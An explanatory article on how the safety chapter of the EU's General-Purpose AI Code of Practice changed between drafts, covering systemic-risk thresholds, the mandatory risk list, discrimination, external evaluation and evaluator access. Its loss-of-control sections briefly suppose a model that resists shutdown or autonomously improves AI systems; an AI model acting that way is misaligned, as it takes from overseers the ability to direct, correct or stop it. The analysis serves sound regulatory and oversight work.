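# How the safety rules in the EU's general-purpose AI Code of Practice changed between drafts, and who signed them

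## What is the Code of Practice, and what does a company gain by signing it?

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary rulebook for companies that develop general-purpose AI models, such as the model behind a chatbot. These models can do many different tasks, and other firms can build them into many products. The European Commission, the EU's executive, published the final text on 10 July 2025, after three public drafts. A company that signs the code (a signatory) takes on Commitments, which state its duties, and the Measures under them, which set out how to fulfil those duties. In exchange, it gets a simpler way to show that it complies with the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence.

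The Code has three chapters. Transparency and Copyright apply to every developer of a general-purpose model, while Safety and Security applies only to developers of the most advanced ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced AI, summarises the last chapter in its *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). A developer writes a Framework, which sets out how it assesses large-scale risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It submits a Model Report on each model's risks and safeguards before release, and must report any serious incident afterwards. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models.

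### The binding law behind a voluntary text

Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties it is based on are compulsory. Two articles of the AI Act set out these duties, and the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, a set of questions and answers from March 2025, describes them.

Article 53 covers every company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Each company must keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request, give firms that build on the model the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law, and publish a summary of the content used for training. Article 55 adds duties for models with systemic risk, which in the AI Act means a risk of large-scale harm specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Their developers must evaluate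 the model, assess and mitigate the systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack. Open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties in Article 53 unless they have systemic risk.

These obligations are compulsory but rather vague. The requirement to "assess and mitigate" systemic risks, for example, does not specify how many tests a developer must run, who should run them, or how much risk is too much. Article 56 therefore provides for codes of practice that spell out how a company may comply. The AI Office and the AI Board, a body with one representative per member state, must ensure that a code covers at least the obligations on general-purpose models, and the AI Office may invite companies to adhere to it (Marcelin and Apraxine, *The European Union's AI code of practice*, European Parliament research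 service, 2025).

The drafters could not redefine the Act's key terms or change the threshold for systemic risk or the rules on fines and liability. The European Commission says in its Q&A on the final text that the Code imposes no obligations and only helps companies meet the ones they already have. This is formally right but a little misleading, because a text that fills in a vague duty settles much of what the duty requires in practice. That is presumably why people fought over the drafts. Marcelin and Apraxine report that some large technology companies think the final text goes beyond the Act.

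### Which models carry systemic risk

The Act ties systemic risk to "high-impact capabilities", which it defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because capabilities are hard to measure, the Act uses the amount of training computation as a proxy. Above 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities and therefore systemic risk. The total includes the main training run, later fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. The Commission's March 2025 answers put the cost of such a model at tens of millions of euros. The rule of thumb for counting as a general-purpose model is 10^23 FLOP, a hundredth of the systemic-risk threshold.

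The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how a company can contest the presumption. The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. In practice this often means before training starts, because companies allocate computing power in advance. With the notification, it may argue that its model is an exception, using evidence such as actual or forecast benchmark results. The company bears the burden of proof and cannot cite its own safeguards, because in the Commission's view even a model with good safeguards poses risks that someone must keep managing. Its duties continue while the Commission reviews the argument. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold, based on criteria such as its number of users.

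The chairs who drafted the safety chapter had assumed it would apply to "only about 5-15 providers", and had repeatedly told the AI Office so, according to their statement accompanying the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They worried that the threshold would make this assumption wrong, citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. Their proposed remedies included raising the threshold, adding others based on capabilities, and giving companies a fast way to contest the presumption.

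The Commission partly accommodated them. Its guidelines, published eight days after the Code, treat "high-impact capabilities" as a level that rises as the frontier moves, and they set out the procedure for contesting. But the number is still 10^25 in the Commission's questions and answers, last updated in July 2026.

A duty such as hiring outside testers is a small expense for Google but could cripple a start-up. If drafters no longer trust the threshold to exclude start-ups, they have a reason to soften such a duty between drafts, even without lobbying.

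### What signing changes

A company signs when someone with authority to bind it, such as a senior executive, completes a form. In its announcement of the final text, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the European Commission promises that signatories will have less administrative burden and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance in other ways.

Signing gives a company more legal certainty because it knows which Measures the AI Office will check. The Commission has said that for signatories it will focus enforcement on whether they adhere to the Code. A company that relies on its own reading of "assess and mitigate" may not find out whether the regulator agrees until the regulator investigates. The Commission may also treat a company's commitments under the Code as a mitigating factor when it sets a fine. Fines can reach 3% of global annual turnover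 or €15 million, whichever is higher, so even a modest reduction could save a very large company a lot of money.

Signatories also got an easier first year. The duties applied from 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them against any company until 2 August 2026, and models already on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Beyond that delay, the Commission promised signatories leniency if they had not yet put every Measure in place, but it has worded this promise in two ways. In its questions and answers on signing, it wrote that the AI Office "will not necessarily" consider such a company to have broken its commitments. In its questions and answers on the final text, it left out "necessarily" and added that the AI Office will not reproach these companies for violating the AI Act.

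A company that does not sign must show compliance by "other adequate means". It has to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they satisfy the Act. The Commission suggests a gap analysis comparing the company's measures with those in the Code. The company can also expect more requests from the AI Office for information and for access to evaluate its models, because the Office will know less about how the company works.

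The gap analysis makes the Code a standard of comparison even for companies that rejected it. The analysis is only a suggestion, and a company may make its case another way, but the AI Office has no other equally detailed description of adequate practice to compare that company with. Deleting a Measure from the Code therefore probably lowers what the AI Office can expect from companies that refused to sign as well as from signatories.

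Signing the Code brings a company convenience and goodwill, which are worth having, but it does not give the company immunity. Under the Act, only harmonised standards, the formal technical standards meant to succeed the Code, create a presumption of conformity, the legal term for a starting assumption that a company complies. Adherence to the Code does not, so a signatory could in principle follow every Measure and still be found to have broken the law. A signatory may opt out of a chapter, losing the benefits only for the duties in that chapter, and may withdraw its signature at any time. When the Code changes, the AI Office must invite signatories to sign the new version.

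### Who wrote the Code, and when

The AI Office ran the process and appointed thirteen independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs to write the drafts. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, its March 2025 account of the process, describes a plenary of nearly 1,000 participants, including companies, academics, civil society groups and rightsholders, which first met on 30 September 2024. The plenary split into four working groups. One dealt with transparency and copyright, and the other three dealt with assessing systemic risk, reducing it by technical means, and reducing it through company governance. Participants discussed each draft in their groups and sent in written comments, and the chairs then revised it. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400 participants, over 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

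Developers of general-purpose models took part in the plenary and also attended separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission justified these workshops by saying that the Code was mainly addressed to the developers. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft came out. The Commission promised to share minutes of the workshops with all participants. In the last round, the chairs planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on other companies' models.

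| Text | Published | Comments due | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November 2024 | Goals, measures and sub-measures |
| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | Objectives, Commitments and Measures, with sample performance indicators |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March 2025 | 18 Commitments, 16 of them on safety and security |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | None | 12 Commitments, 10 of them on safety and security |

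Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft, and the chairs received 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs published the second draft three weeks after comments closed. The third draft was due in the week of 17 February but appeared on 11 March, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission finally publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. It contained 16 safety Commitments, by the count in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025), while the final text has ten. The number of Commitments is a poor measure of strength, because drafters can merge two Commitments without weakening either, or keep a Commitment's heading while removing the substance of its Measures.

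Only the final delay mattered legally. Article 56 required codes to be ready by 2 May 2025, so that companies would have three months to prepare before their duties began on 2 August. The chairs missed that deadline by almost ten weeks, which left companies 23 days to prepare. The Commission was also asking existing developers to sign before 1 August, so companies that wanted to be among the first signatories had about three weeks to study the final text and get their executives to agree.

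Marcelin and Apraxine point out that the Code was supposed to clarify the AI Act, a law from the Commission's previous term, and that the new Commission had since made competitiveness and simpler rules its priority. Several European industries were calling for a pause in the Act, but in July 2025 the Commission replied that the legal deadlines would stand.

### Why companies had leverage, and where it stopped

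The EU needed the main developers to sign the Code. If they had all ignored it, the AI Office would have had to judge each company's own compliance scheme, and it was short of staff. In their closing statement, the chairs urged the Commission to expand the office's safety unit to 100 people. Marcelin and Apraxine call securing the signatures of all major providers an important step in implementing the Act. Because these companies could withhold signatures the EU badly wanted, they were in a position to ask for changes.

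Some commentators thought that companies had too little say. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, noted that developers of general-purpose models made up only around 4% of the participants, and warned that the Code might not work in practice unless they had a larger role. But headcount is a poor measure of influence. Rightsholders and universities can object to a draft, but only developers can refuse to sign it, and only developers had private workshops with the chairs as the drafting began. The article's prediction that a code must suit the companies it addresses in order to work is more serious, and it describes the leverage those companies have.

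A company that refuses to sign the Code must still comply with Articles 53 and 55. It faces the same fines as a signatory and more questions from the regulator. Article 56 also allowed the Commission to set common rules for every provider if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found the code inadequate. Companies that prolonged the negotiations until the Code failed therefore risked facing mandatory rules instead.

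How much these limits held companies back depends on the provision. Article 55 clearly requires developers to evaluate their models, so threatening not to sign could achieve nothing on that point. The article is much less clear about who must do the testing or how long they should get. The threat had force there because the Commission could not be sure a court would require the same details. As the Commission concedes in its guidelines, only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. I would therefore expect industry pressure to change the Code's specifics but not its general duties. The Commission's fallback of imposing detailed rules itself was also probably weaker than it looks. Doing so would have been awkward while it was promising simpler rules, and it had no power to fine anyone under these articles before August 2026.

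### The finding that the Code is adequate

On 1 August 2025, the day before the duties began to apply, the Commission published its opinion that the Code "adequately covers" Articles 53 and 55, according to CADE's *EU Commission endorses General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as tool for compliance*. The AI Board had to reach its own view, and Digital Policy Alert's tracker entry *European Commission and AI Board determined General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* records a positive finding by both bodies on the same date. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now describes the Code as an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. The adequacy finding gave the signatures their legal effect and removed the Commission's ground for imposing its own common rules.

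To judge the Code's adequacy, the Commission and the Board had to assess whether it covers the obligations in the two articles. A text can pass that test and still be much weaker or stronger than the previous draft. For example, under Article 56 a code should contain performance indicators "as appropriate". The second draft included some preliminary examples, but the final text has no formal indicators. The Commission noted the gap and accepted it because it considered the Code's reporting commitments adequate for the time being.

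## Which risks must developers assess, and how did the list change?

Under the Code's safety chapter, a developer identifies the systemic risks that its model poses, analyses each one, decides whether it is acceptable, and reduces it if it is not. Because a risk that the developer fails to identify would not be analysed or reduced, the Code names some risks that every signatory must assess, whatever it thinks of its own model. The first draft named six, the second draft five, and the third draft and the final text four.

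### The list in the four texts

According to Latham & Watkins, a law firm, the first draft listed six risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks; loss of control over a model; the automated use of models for AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale discrimination. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* merged automated research into loss of control, which it renamed "loss of human oversight". The Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) restored the name "loss of control" and removed discrimination from the list. The final text kept the remaining four risks but rewrote their definitions.

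| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Cyber offence | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Loss of control | Mandatory | Mandatory, as "loss of human oversight" | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Automated AI research | Mandatory | Part of loss of human oversight | Part of loss of control | Part of loss of control |
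| Manipulation | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory | Mandatory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Mandatory | Mandatory | Off the list; an example of other risks to consider | Off the list; an example that developers draw on when they look for other risks |
| Other systemic risks | Draft suggests that others may exist | Developers "encouraged" to consider them | Mandatory if reasonably foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities | Developers must follow a set process to find them |

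The entry for the first draft's other risks comes from DLA Piper's *EU AI Office publishes a first draft of the General-Purpose AI Code*, which gives risks to public health as an example.

The entry on cyber risks hardly changed, and the entry on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risks grew a little. The second draft covered attacks with CBRN weapons, the third added accidents, and the final text added the release and distribution of dangerous materials.

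The definition of loss of control became broader. The second draft defined it as people being unable to oversee or control a powerful autonomous model, which might then threaten public safety or cause another systemic risk. The third draft referred to "large-scale safety or security threats". The final text drops the condition that such threats might follow, and defines the risk as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A developer can no longer argue that a model that resists shutdown falls outside the definition just because nobody has shown how it would cause a disaster.

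Automated AI research had its own heading in the first draft but not in the final text, which somewhat weakened its place in the Code. Gilbert + Tobin's *EU's draft AI code* describes the first draft's concern that automation could greatly speed up AI development and lead to unpredictable results. In the final text, a model "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" is one way humans might lose control. This wording fits a model that runs research by itself better than one that makes a company's human researchers several times faster while they stay in charge, although that could also speed up development a great deal. The final text does list the capability to automate AI research among the sources of risk that developers must examine. But signatories must define risk levels, which the Code calls tiers, for each named risk, so they need a tier for loss of control but do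 not clearly need one for automated research.

The definition of manipulation changed the most. The first two drafts focused on democracy, and both gave election interference as an example. The third draft focused on individual decisions, covering distortion of people's behaviour that led them to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, in a way likely to cause significant harm on a large scale. Large-scale fraud replaced election interference as an example. The entry no longer mentioned democracy, and "democratic processes" appeared only in the separate list of other risks, where the second draft had already put them. As a guide, the third draft treated the risk as present unless a developer could rule out, without reasonable doubt, that its model would enable the subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques described in the Commission's guidelines on banned AI practices.

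The final text dropped that guide, which weakened the provision. But the new wording covers the distortion of beliefs as well as behaviour, no longer requires a changed decision, and mentions harm to democracy again. A model that shifts the political beliefs of millions of people without leading any of them to a particular decision fits the final definition much better than the third draft's.

### What the third draft left to developers

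Discrimination is the only risk that the drafters removed from the mandatory list without putting it under another heading. Perkins Coie and Mondaq's *EU Unveils First Draft of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* both say the first draft's entry covered illegal discrimination. The second draft kept the limit to illegal discrimination and excluded intentional misuse. Its two examples were the widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decisions and downstream products that inherit a model's discriminatory patterns.

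The third draft split risks between two appendices. Appendix 1.1 listed the four "selected" risks, which every developer had to assess. Appendix 1.2 listed other types of risk "for potential consideration" in three groups: public health, safety and security; fundamental rights; and society as a whole. The second group included non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and child sexual abuse material.

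The research organisation Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), the human rights group WITNESS, and members of the European Parliament objected that this made fundamental rights optional. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* pointed out that discrimination had moved from a compulsory list to an optional one, leaving only four risks that developers had to assess. In a joint letter with other civil society groups, the digital rights non-profit Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2025) argued that the omissions misled developers about the risks their models could carry and about their duties under the Act.

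The critics were right that a firm duty on discrimination had become a conditional one. Their criticism is weaker for most of the other risks in Appendix 1.2. The second draft did not require developers to assess privacy or the spread of illegal content in full. One passage committed signatories to "considering" such risks, and another only "invited" them to draw on the same list. The third draft imposed a firmer duty, because Measure II.3.1 said that signatories "shall" select any other systemic risk they could reasonably foresee, provided that it was specific to the model's high-impact capabilities.

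The drafters were partly to blame for the confusion. A note under Appendix 1.2 described these as additional risks that developers "may choose to assess and mitigate in the future", which is hard to reconcile with the word "shall" in the Measure. The Measure should have prevailed, because the note only explained the changes, but a company that wanted to do the minimum could have quoted the note in its defence.

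The third draft also loosened the requirements for any unlisted risk a developer selected. Under the second draft, a developer had to define tiers for every risk it identified, including a level it considered unacceptable. The third draft required tiers only for the four selected risks and made them optional for others. The drafters explained that tiers might not suit every risk. This is plausible, since it is easier to specify what a model must be able to do to help build a weapon than how much harm to privacy is too much. But a developer that sets no limit in advance can more easily decide that whatever it finds is acceptable.

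The dispute began before the third draft. Discrimination was still on the mandatory list in the first draft, but CDT (2024) complained that the draft paid too little attention to evidenced risks to fundamental rights and too much to "theoretical safety risks of unclear likelihood". CDT therefore wanted more than the return of discrimination to the mandatory list.

### Does discrimination meet the Act's definition?

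The third draft explains that the drafters "sharpened" the list to focus on risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that they dropped some risks they considered serious because they thought other laws would handle them better.

The argument about capabilities rests on Article 3(65) of the AI Act, which sets three conditions for a systemic risk:

- The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, those of the most advanced models.
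- It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It must be able to spread at scale across the value chain, which includes the firms that build products on a model.

Large-scale discrimination can easily meet the conditions on impact and spread. The Act names fundamental rights, and the second draft's example of biased downstream products closely fits a risk that spreads across the value chain. It is less clear whether discrimination is "specific to" the most advanced capabilities.

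On the strictest reading, a risk would qualify as systemic only if weaker models did not pose it at all. That would exclude discrimination, because small models and ordinary scoring software can discriminate too. It would probably also exclude manipulation and much of cyber offence, since fraudsters and hackers did plenty of damage before frontier models existed. The case for treating manipulation and cyber offence as systemic risks is that the most advanced models may make them much worse. If that is enough to include manipulation, discrimination should be judged by the same test.

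CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) offers some evidence that it could pass. The paper cites research in which larger language models understood African-American English better than smaller ones did but were more prejudiced against it, which suggests that bias doesn't necessarily disappear as models improve.

It does not settle the legal question, however, because prejudice in a model's language is not the same as illegal discrimination in European hiring or lending. A risk can also grow steadily with a model's size without being specific to the largest models. The final text treats being specific to high-impact capabilities as an "essential" characteristic of a systemic risk, and increasing with capabilities as only a "contributing" one.

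The second draft's wording did not help the case for keeping discrimination on the list, because it attributed the risk to model "propensities" (tendencies), whereas Article 3(65) refers to capabilities. Loss of control also depends partly on a model's tendencies. But a model that resists shutdown needs considerable ability to endanger the public, while a mediocre model can discriminate against many people if enough companies use it.

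The drafters could not solve this problem by declaring discrimination a systemic risk, because a list that went further than the Act would have been open to challenge. In a note in the second draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" must mean the same thing for every developer, including those that do not sign the Code, and that the risk lists might therefore belong in its own guidelines.

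The Act's definition thus gives a good reason not to presume that discrimination is a systemic risk of every frontier model, but no reason to presume that discrimination isn't a systemic risk. Article 3(65) expressly mentions fundamental rights, so a developer cannot dismiss a risk merely because it concerns rights rather than physical safety, and must examine what its particular model adds to that risk.

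The argument about other laws is weaker. The drafters pointed to the AI Act's rules on AI systems, the EU's data protection regulation (GDPR), and its laws on digital services and digital markets. CDT replied that these laws do not address the risks to rights from general-purpose models unless the Code adds specific protections. This reply has some merit. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants may have legal duties of its own, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or retrain the model. The developer is better placed to find and fix a bias that hundreds of products share.

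More importantly, a developer's duty under Article 55 to assess and mitigate discrimination depends on whether discrimination is a systemic risk, not on how well other laws deal with it. The third draft's preamble acknowledged that a gap in the Code would not excuse developers from their responsibility for systemic risks.

The shorter list also had a practical case behind it. The second draft's criteria for choosing risks included whether developers could assess a risk and whether some had already done so. The joint letter notes that the chairs' explanation of the third draft cites the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. These frameworks are good evidence of what leading companies know how to test, but not of what the Act covers, because the companies wrote them for their own purposes.

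### The final text's search for other risks

The final text, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it, lists the four mandatory risks in Appendix 1.4. It replaces the third draft's list "for potential consideration" with a process under Measure 2.1 that every signatory must follow.

The developer first lists the potentially systemic risks that its model could pose. It works from the five types in Appendix 1.1: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The appendix gives examples that signatories "will draw upon", including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, freedom of expression and democratic processes. Public mental health and the concentration of power are new examples.

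While compiling the list, the developer must consider what it knows about its own model and similar ones, including serious incidents and near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office or the Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk on the list and decides which ones are systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must have three essential characteristics, which match the conditions in Article 3(65).

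The final text is stricter than the third draft in several ways. The third draft told developers to consider its other types of risk "as appropriate" and to assess further only those they could reasonably foresee. Under the final text, developers must compile the list of risks even if they expect to find none. It also adds capabilities that could cause "persistent and serious infringement of fundamental rights" to the sources of risk. The AI Office can also give developers evidence that they must take into account.

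The final text also tightened the rules on tiers. For a risk outside the mandatory four, a developer must define tiers or, if tiers are unsuitable, define other criteria for deciding whether the risk is acceptable and justify those criteria in its Framework. This is slightly more flexible than the second draft, which required tiers for every identified risk, but it reverses most of the loosening in the third draft.

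The final text is looser in one small respect. The third draft included the views of groups likely to be affected among the considerations for selecting other risks. Measure 2.1 of the final text does not mention those groups directly. It refers to general information about risks, which a developer may gather in several ways, including community consultations.

For most risks to fundamental rights, the final text tightened the rules more than the third draft had loosened them. Signatories now have to look for risks to privacy or democratic processes, something the second draft largely left voluntary. The rule on discrimination, however, became weaker, even though the procedure around it became stronger. Every signatory previously had to assess this risk in full, but now has to consider it and may then rule it out.

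The effect of the weakening depends on how strictly the AI Office reads "specific to". The chairs wanted the rules to cover only a few developers. In their closing statement, they asked the Commission to say in its enforcement priorities that the obligations apply only to risks specific to the frontier of capabilities. A strict reading would spare developers of ordinary models a lot of work, but it would also make it easier for the developer of a frontier model to leave discrimination out of its risk assessment.

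### A hiring model under three texts

Suppose a company releases a frontier model and recruitment firms across the EU build it into tools that rank job applications. The model tends to rank applicants from one ethnic minority below equally qualified applicants from other groups. Nobody intended this, and many of the resulting rejections are illegal.

Under the second draft, the developer would have had to treat large-scale illegal discrimination as a systemic risk from the start. It could not have avoided this by arguing that bias is also common in weaker models. Its Framework would have needed an unacceptable risk tier, perhaps defined by a certain gap in how the model ranked equally qualified applicants, and measures to keep the model below that tier. The developer would then have estimated the risk and compared it with the tier. The draft excluded intentional misuse, so it did not cover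 a recruiter who deliberately told the model to reject minority applicants.

Under the third draft, the developer would have asked whether it could reasonably foresee the problem. It probably could, since the draft listed discriminatory bias as a source of systemic risk. But the developer would also have asked whether the risk was specific to high-impact capabilities. If a much weaker model ranked the applicants the same way, the developer could have recorded this in its Model Report and stopped there. If it had selected the risk, it would have had to describe how the harm could come about and analyse the risk, but it would not have had to define any tiers.

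Under the final text, the developer must consider non-discrimination when it compiles its list of risks. It looks at the model's bias and the number of businesses that use the model, which both count as sources of risk. If a weaker model produces the same rankings, the developer may still conclude that the risk is not specific to advanced capabilities and stop assessing it.

The result could be different if the bias depends on what the new model can do. For example, the model might infer an applicant's ethnicity from subtle features of their writing that older models miss, and mark them down for it. The developer would then struggle to deny that the risk is specific to the model's capabilities. Once the developer identifies the risk as systemic, it must estimate the likelihood and severity of the harm, set risk tiers or justify other criteria, and hold back the model if the risk is unacceptable.

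The developer makes the initial judgement in both cases, but it must record its key decisions, and the AI Office can ask to see the record. If the developer wrongly rules out discrimination and later learns that its model was involved in a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, it must normally report this within 15 days and take such incidents into account when it next identifies risks. These duties would apply only after the recruiters' tools had already turned applicants away.

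## How did the rules on outside testing and on halting a release change?

The final text of the Code strengthened the requirement that a developer hold back a model whose systemic risks are unacceptable. It kept the requirement for tests by independent external evaluators, who have no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but widened the exceptions. Both rules limit the conflict of interest that arises when a developer tests its own model and decides whether the risks are acceptable, often with a launch date in mind.

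### Outside testing in the four texts

Under Sub-Measure 17.1 of the first draft, which appears in The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large scale models*, signatories would have had to ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". It gave the AI Office and suitable third parties as examples of testers, who might also review some of the company's own evidence. It made no exception for any kind of model with systemic risk, but a company could have argued that a brief test was "sufficient".

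The Decoder pointed out that the AI Act did not provide for such audits. The drafters later cited Article 55 and Recital 114 as the legal basis. But Article 55 does not specify who must do the testing, and recitals explain a law but do not create duties.

The European Commission's second draft raised outside testing to a separate Commitment, headed "External risk assessment". The third draft kept the Commitment and added a detailed Measure to it. From 2 November 2025, independent assessors would have to assess every systemic risk the developer had identified, and do so before the model went on the market. Models that were "similarly safe as or safer than" an existing one were exempt, as were "safely derived" models, such as a compressed version of a model that had already passed. A company that could not find a qualified assessor could still release its model, but it had to treat the missing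 assessment as a source of uncertainty.

Nine days after the third draft came out, interface (2025), a European think tank on technology policy, described mandatory outside assessment before release as "fiercely contested". It argued that stringent third-party assessments were vital to the integrity of companies' safety processes.

The final text, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces, moved the rule on outside testing to Appendix 3.5. Signatories must still follow it, because Measure 3.2 requires them to evaluate their models as Appendix 3 specifies. More importantly, the final text narrowed what the outsiders do. The third draft called for "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations", while the final text calls only for model evaluations. An evaluator tests the model, for example to see whether it can help a novice plan an attack. An assessor could also have checked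 whether the company had imagined the right scenarios or underestimated the likely harm. The change weakened the rule, because a company can get its tests right and still draw the wrong conclusion from them.

### Appendix 3.5, step by step

A developer that follows the final text goes through these steps before it places a model on the market:

1. For each systemic risk it has identified, it checks whether the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. If so, it needs no outside tests for that risk.
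2. Otherwise it starts looking for evaluators early, for example through a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notifies those it finds.
3. It checks that they know the risk well, have experience in evaluating models and have adequate information security. They must also agree to protect confidential business information if they need access to it.
4. It gives them access to the model, information, time and other resources. Their tests come on top of the company's own.
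5. If it fails to appoint a qualified evaluator despite the search, it may go ahead without one. It must then take the extra uncertainty into account when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
6. In its Model Report it explains its choice of evaluator and includes any available report from them, or justifies the exception it used.

The search in step 2 became more demanding, from the third draft's example of a call lasting at least two weeks to 20 business days, or about four weeks. But the third draft excused companies that failed to "identify" assessors, while the final text excuses those that fail to "appoint" them. On a literal reading, a company could find a qualified evaluator, fail to agree on a price or a date, and still use the exception. It would have to defend this in the Model Report, and the AI Office could reasonably ask what it had offered the evaluator.

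Small companies can ask the AI Office for help but have no general exemption. The evaluators cannot veto a release, and the company only has to report whether and how their input informed its decision.

### When is a model "similarly safe or safer"?

Appendix 2 answers this in two parts. The first concerns the older model that serves as the yardstick, which the Code calls a safe reference model. It must meet three conditions:

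- The model was on the market before the safety chapter came out on 10 July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office has its Model Report.
- The company knows enough about the model's design, abilities and safeguards. The Code assumes this for a company's own models, and for other models if the company has all the information it would need to assess them in full, including the parameters (the numbers that a model learns in training).
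- There are no other reasonable grounds to believe that the model's systemic risks are unacceptable.

The second part compares the new model with the reference, one risk at a time:

- The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, both for general capabilities and for capabilities that matter to the risk in question. The company may disregard minor gains that do not materially increase the risk.
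- The company knows of no difference in capabilities, tendencies or safeguards that could foreseeably increase the risk materially, and has no other reasonable grounds to believe that the risk has gone up.

When applying these tests, the company must leave a "sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors and for what it does not know about the reference model.

The exception is sensible because there are few qualified evaluators, and they would learn little from retesting every cheaper or slightly adjusted version of a model. The drafters said they wanted to avoid duplicated work, but in their notes on "safely derived" models they warned that a broad definition of similar models could "potentially open a big loop-hole" and asked for critical feedback. Safely derived models had to be derived directly from the original. The final text dropped that category and kept only the broader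 one, which does not require the models to be related.

The final text also loosened the broader category. Under the third draft, a model could not qualify if it had any additional modality (a type of input or output, such as speech), capability or affordance (something it has the means to do, such as using a browser). Under the final text, such an addition matters only if the company could foresee that it would materially increase the risk. The permission to disregard minor gains is also new. The third draft compared whole models, so a model that was more dangerous in one respect needed outside assessment for every risk. The final text exempts such a model from outside tests for the other risks.

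A model that was on sale before the Code came out can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it. The third draft had a similar rule with a cut-off of 2 May 2025. The later date added ten weeks' worth of models, including Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, released on 22 May, which the chairs named as one of the most advanced models on the EU market. The effect is limited, because a new model that clearly outscores Claude 4 Opus on general benchmarks cannot use it as a reference. The rule therefore helps companies release more models at the mid-2025 level, but not models that advance the frontier.

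A series of small updates is a bigger problem, because a model exempted from outside testing can become a reference once the company has completed its assessment and the AI Office has the report. Appendix 2 does not require outsiders to have tested the reference. A company could therefore compare each version with the last, treat each gain as minor, and end up with a model appreciably more capable than the last one outsiders tested. The AI Office could object, because signatories accept that the Code should be read in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk. But the Office would first have to notice the pattern across several Model Reports.

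The exception also depends on differences the company already knows about, but outside testers are useful partly because they find problems the company has missed. A lower benchmark score is good evidence that a model is less capable, but much weaker evidence that its safeguards work or that it behaves as intended.

The final text is stricter in a few respects. Under the third draft, companies could assume they knew enough about any fully open-source model to use it as a reference. Now they need everything a full assessment would require. Also, if a reference model loses its status, perhaps because of a serious incident, the company now has six months to find another reference or complete the tests it skipped. Six months is a long time to leave the company's model on the market, although the separate duty to act on unacceptable risks still applies.

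### What evaluators can see and publish

If a model refuses to explain how to make a pathogen, outside testers learn that its refusals work against that question, but not what it could explain to someone who got around them. Evaluators therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which follows instructions and has not been trained to refuse dangerous ones.

Both the third draft and the final text provide for giving testers access to a model before release. The third draft listed access to the model without safeguards, to its written reasoning (its chain of thought) and to the raw scores behind its choice of words, all "as necessary". It also told companies to give the lowest level of access that allowed rigorous tests. The final text drops that instruction and requires "adequate" access, including to the version with the fewest safety mitigations, as appropriate. This is slightly stronger,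 since companies can no longer start from the minimum. They may still weigh the security risks of deeper access, and must run background checks on contractors who could access unreleased parameters.

The time allowed for evaluators hardly changed. For most risks and methods, 20 business days could "indicate" enough time in the third draft, and at least 20 business days "is appropriate" in the final text. Both figures are examples, so a company can justify a shorter period, for instance for a routine test with an established method. The third draft's provision on time also covered how closely the model under test resembled the one that would go on sale. The final provision omits this, although a test of an early version can miss abilities that the model gains later.

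Measure 3.5 of the final text requires companies to give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to models after release. This access must cover the most capable version on the market, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought of both where available. Most of this duty comes from the third draft, which already required free research credits and access to models "without certain mitigations". The final text adds an explicit right to see chains of thought after release and a range of ways to provide access, including on-site testing and hardware supplied by the company.

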